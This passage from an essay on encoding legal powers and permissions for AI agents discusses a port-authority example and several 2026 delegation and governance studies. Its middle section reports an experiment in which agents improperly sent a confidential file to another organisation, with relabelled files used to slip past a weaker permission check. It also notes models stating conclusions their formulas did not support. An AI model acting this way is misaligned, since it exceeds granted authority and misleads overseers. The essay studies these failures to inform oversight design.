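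Missing half the relevant provisions would be serious in test 5, where one protective clause decides whether the auditor keeps the job. But the experts had already done the Hohfeldian analysis and the models only had to search it, so a model could do well without being able to tell a power from a duty.

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can separate power from permission, or an office from the person who holds it. A simple test of the first distinction would use four closure notices, one for each combination of power and permission. For each notice, the model would output whether the port is closed and whether the signer did wrong. A model that treated power and permission as the same thing would be right about the port when the signer had both or neither, and wrong when the signer had only one. It would still get full marks if the test left out the cases where the signer had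 only one.

A test of the distinction between office and holder could keep the text of a notice fixed and change its time from 11 am to 1 pm, or swap Ana's and Ben's names throughout. The models in the studies above all have stronger successors, and a current model would probably pass if the decree of 1 June were on the same page as the notice. The test would be more informative if the decree were placed among hundreds of others and Ana insisted that it was only a draft.

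### Stopping an action or discouraging it

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment that involves both the second and third ways of joining rules to a model. An AI agent working for an organisation, Alpha, has a confidential file. It can give the job to a specialist inside Alpha or to a more attractive one at another organisation, Beta. The file may go to Beta only after approval or, in some scenarios, after authorised removal of sensitive content. In other scenarios, merely relabelling the file makes the system display it as free to share, although the original restriction still applies.

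The full suite has 5,280 runs. The main study compares six arrangements, with 384 runs each:

| Arrangement | Runs in which the file improperly went to Beta |
|---|---|
| No rule | 46 |
| A brief written rule | 27 |
| A detailed written rule | 0 |
| A detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| A program that checks the permission currently displayed | 22 |
| A program that checks the original restriction and any later approval | 0 |

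The two arrangements with no violations worked differently. Agents with the detailed rule never tried to send the file improperly, whereas agents under the better program tried in 51 runs and the program stopped them each time. In 44 of those runs the agent then finished the job properly, so blocking an action need not stop the work.

All 22 failures of the weaker program came from relabelled files, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, caused 18 of them. At the port, the weaker program is like checking whether Ana's account is currently marked "authorised", while the better one is like tracing that mark back to a valid decree, as test 6 requires.

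The success of the detailed written rule is impressive but easy to overrate. The rule stated that ordinary changes to a file don't remove restrictions, which directly addressed the loophole in the experiment. Nobody can write such a warning about a loophole they haven't thought of. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 1%. The main study used small or dated models, such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so current models might follow the rule more reliably, or might be better at finding ways around it.

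### Do the new proposals for delegation include powers?

Abdullah X's better program recognises "authority-changing events". An approval makes a forbidden transfer permitted, so it has the form of a Hohfeldian power. In the delegation experiment, however, the designers fix in advance which events change authority. The study varies whether a transfer has approval, but not whether the approver still holds the post needed to give it. It therefore includes a power to lift one restriction, but not a power to appoint an approver or rewrite the rule.

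Two other proposals from 2026 concern agents that hand work to other agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition leaves open whether "authority" means a power to bind someone or a permission to use tools and data.

Tomašev and colleagues identify a danger that would arise with any chain of agents at the port. They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from organisation theory, meaning the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Suppose Ana's assistant instructs a scheduling agent, which instructs the agent that runs the signals. If a closure looks routine and each agent treats it as inside its zone, no one checks whether Ana is still harbour master. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and question a request that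 is technically safe but doubtful in context.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) is more exact and represents users, agents and resources as a graph. A request succeeds if the user belongs to the set that has the required relation to the resource. A delegation adds links, with conditions such as an expiry time, and each further delegation must be narrower than the one before. The system checks inherited authority at each request, so if Ana's access ended at noon, an assistant that depended on it would lose access too. This would address Zhou and Zhang's concern about forgotten credentials.

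Delegating is a modest power to change norms, because it gives an agent a permission it lacked. But delegates receive permission to act on resources such as documents and mailboxes, whereas a notice closing the port changes what captains must do, and captains are not a resource of the port authority. The narrowing rule also fits assistants better than officeholders, since the mayor can appoint a harbour master without being able to close the port. A designer could treat "harbour master" as a group in the graph and let a valid decree change its membership, but the rule that makes a decree valid would have to come from outside the graph.

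### Should the model just read the law?

There is a good case for leaving these judgments to a capable model. Gemini 3 Pro did better on yes-or-no tax questions without the solver, and the accuracy of direct answers about tax owed rose from 10% for GPT-4o to 82% for GPT-5.1. Later gains have presumably made the solver less necessary. Formalising a statute also fixes one reading of it, and the coders of the copyright provisions couldn't agree on one. A model can consider the purpose of a clause, a court ruling from last week and the odd fact that Ana wants a rival's file sent to her home address. The law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would need to read law this way, since nobody will formalise all of it.

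*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, by eFLINT's designers, separates interpreting a rule, deciding which facts fit its terms, and working out the result. Formal rules make only the last step unambiguous, and people can still dispute the other two in court.

The case for a formal layer rests less on accuracy than on oversight, consistency and safety. Ben, the mayor and a captain can all inspect a written rule before anything happens. The rule applies in the same way whoever is asking, so Ana can't change the result with flattery. It also limits the damage if the model has the wrong goal or has been deceived, as the 51 blocked attempts illustrate. A model's own explanation offers weaker assurance because models often reported conclusions that their formulas didn't support.

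Nanda and colleagues want legal AI to give one of three kinds of output: a definite answer, a set of competing obligations, or a warning that it may have missed something. They argue that better training can't remove a conflict between treaties, but that structured rules can display it. They're right that training can't remove the conflict, but a good enough model could report it without a formal layer. It could read Ben's and Carla's decrees in test 7, for example, and answer that the law doesn't yet settle who is harbour master. Explicit rules would still make it harder for the model to choose one side without anyone noticing.

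The arguments for the formal layer are strongest for questions with short answers that many people rely on, such as who holds the post and which forms of notice close the port. These questions need few rules, so a lawyer could check every line. The arguments are weakest for test 3, where the system has to judge why Ana wants the records. A port could also have the model read the Act independently and compare its answer with the solver's. If the two disagree about who is harbour master, the question should go to the clerk who keeps the register of decrees, since Ana and Ben each have an interest in the answer.
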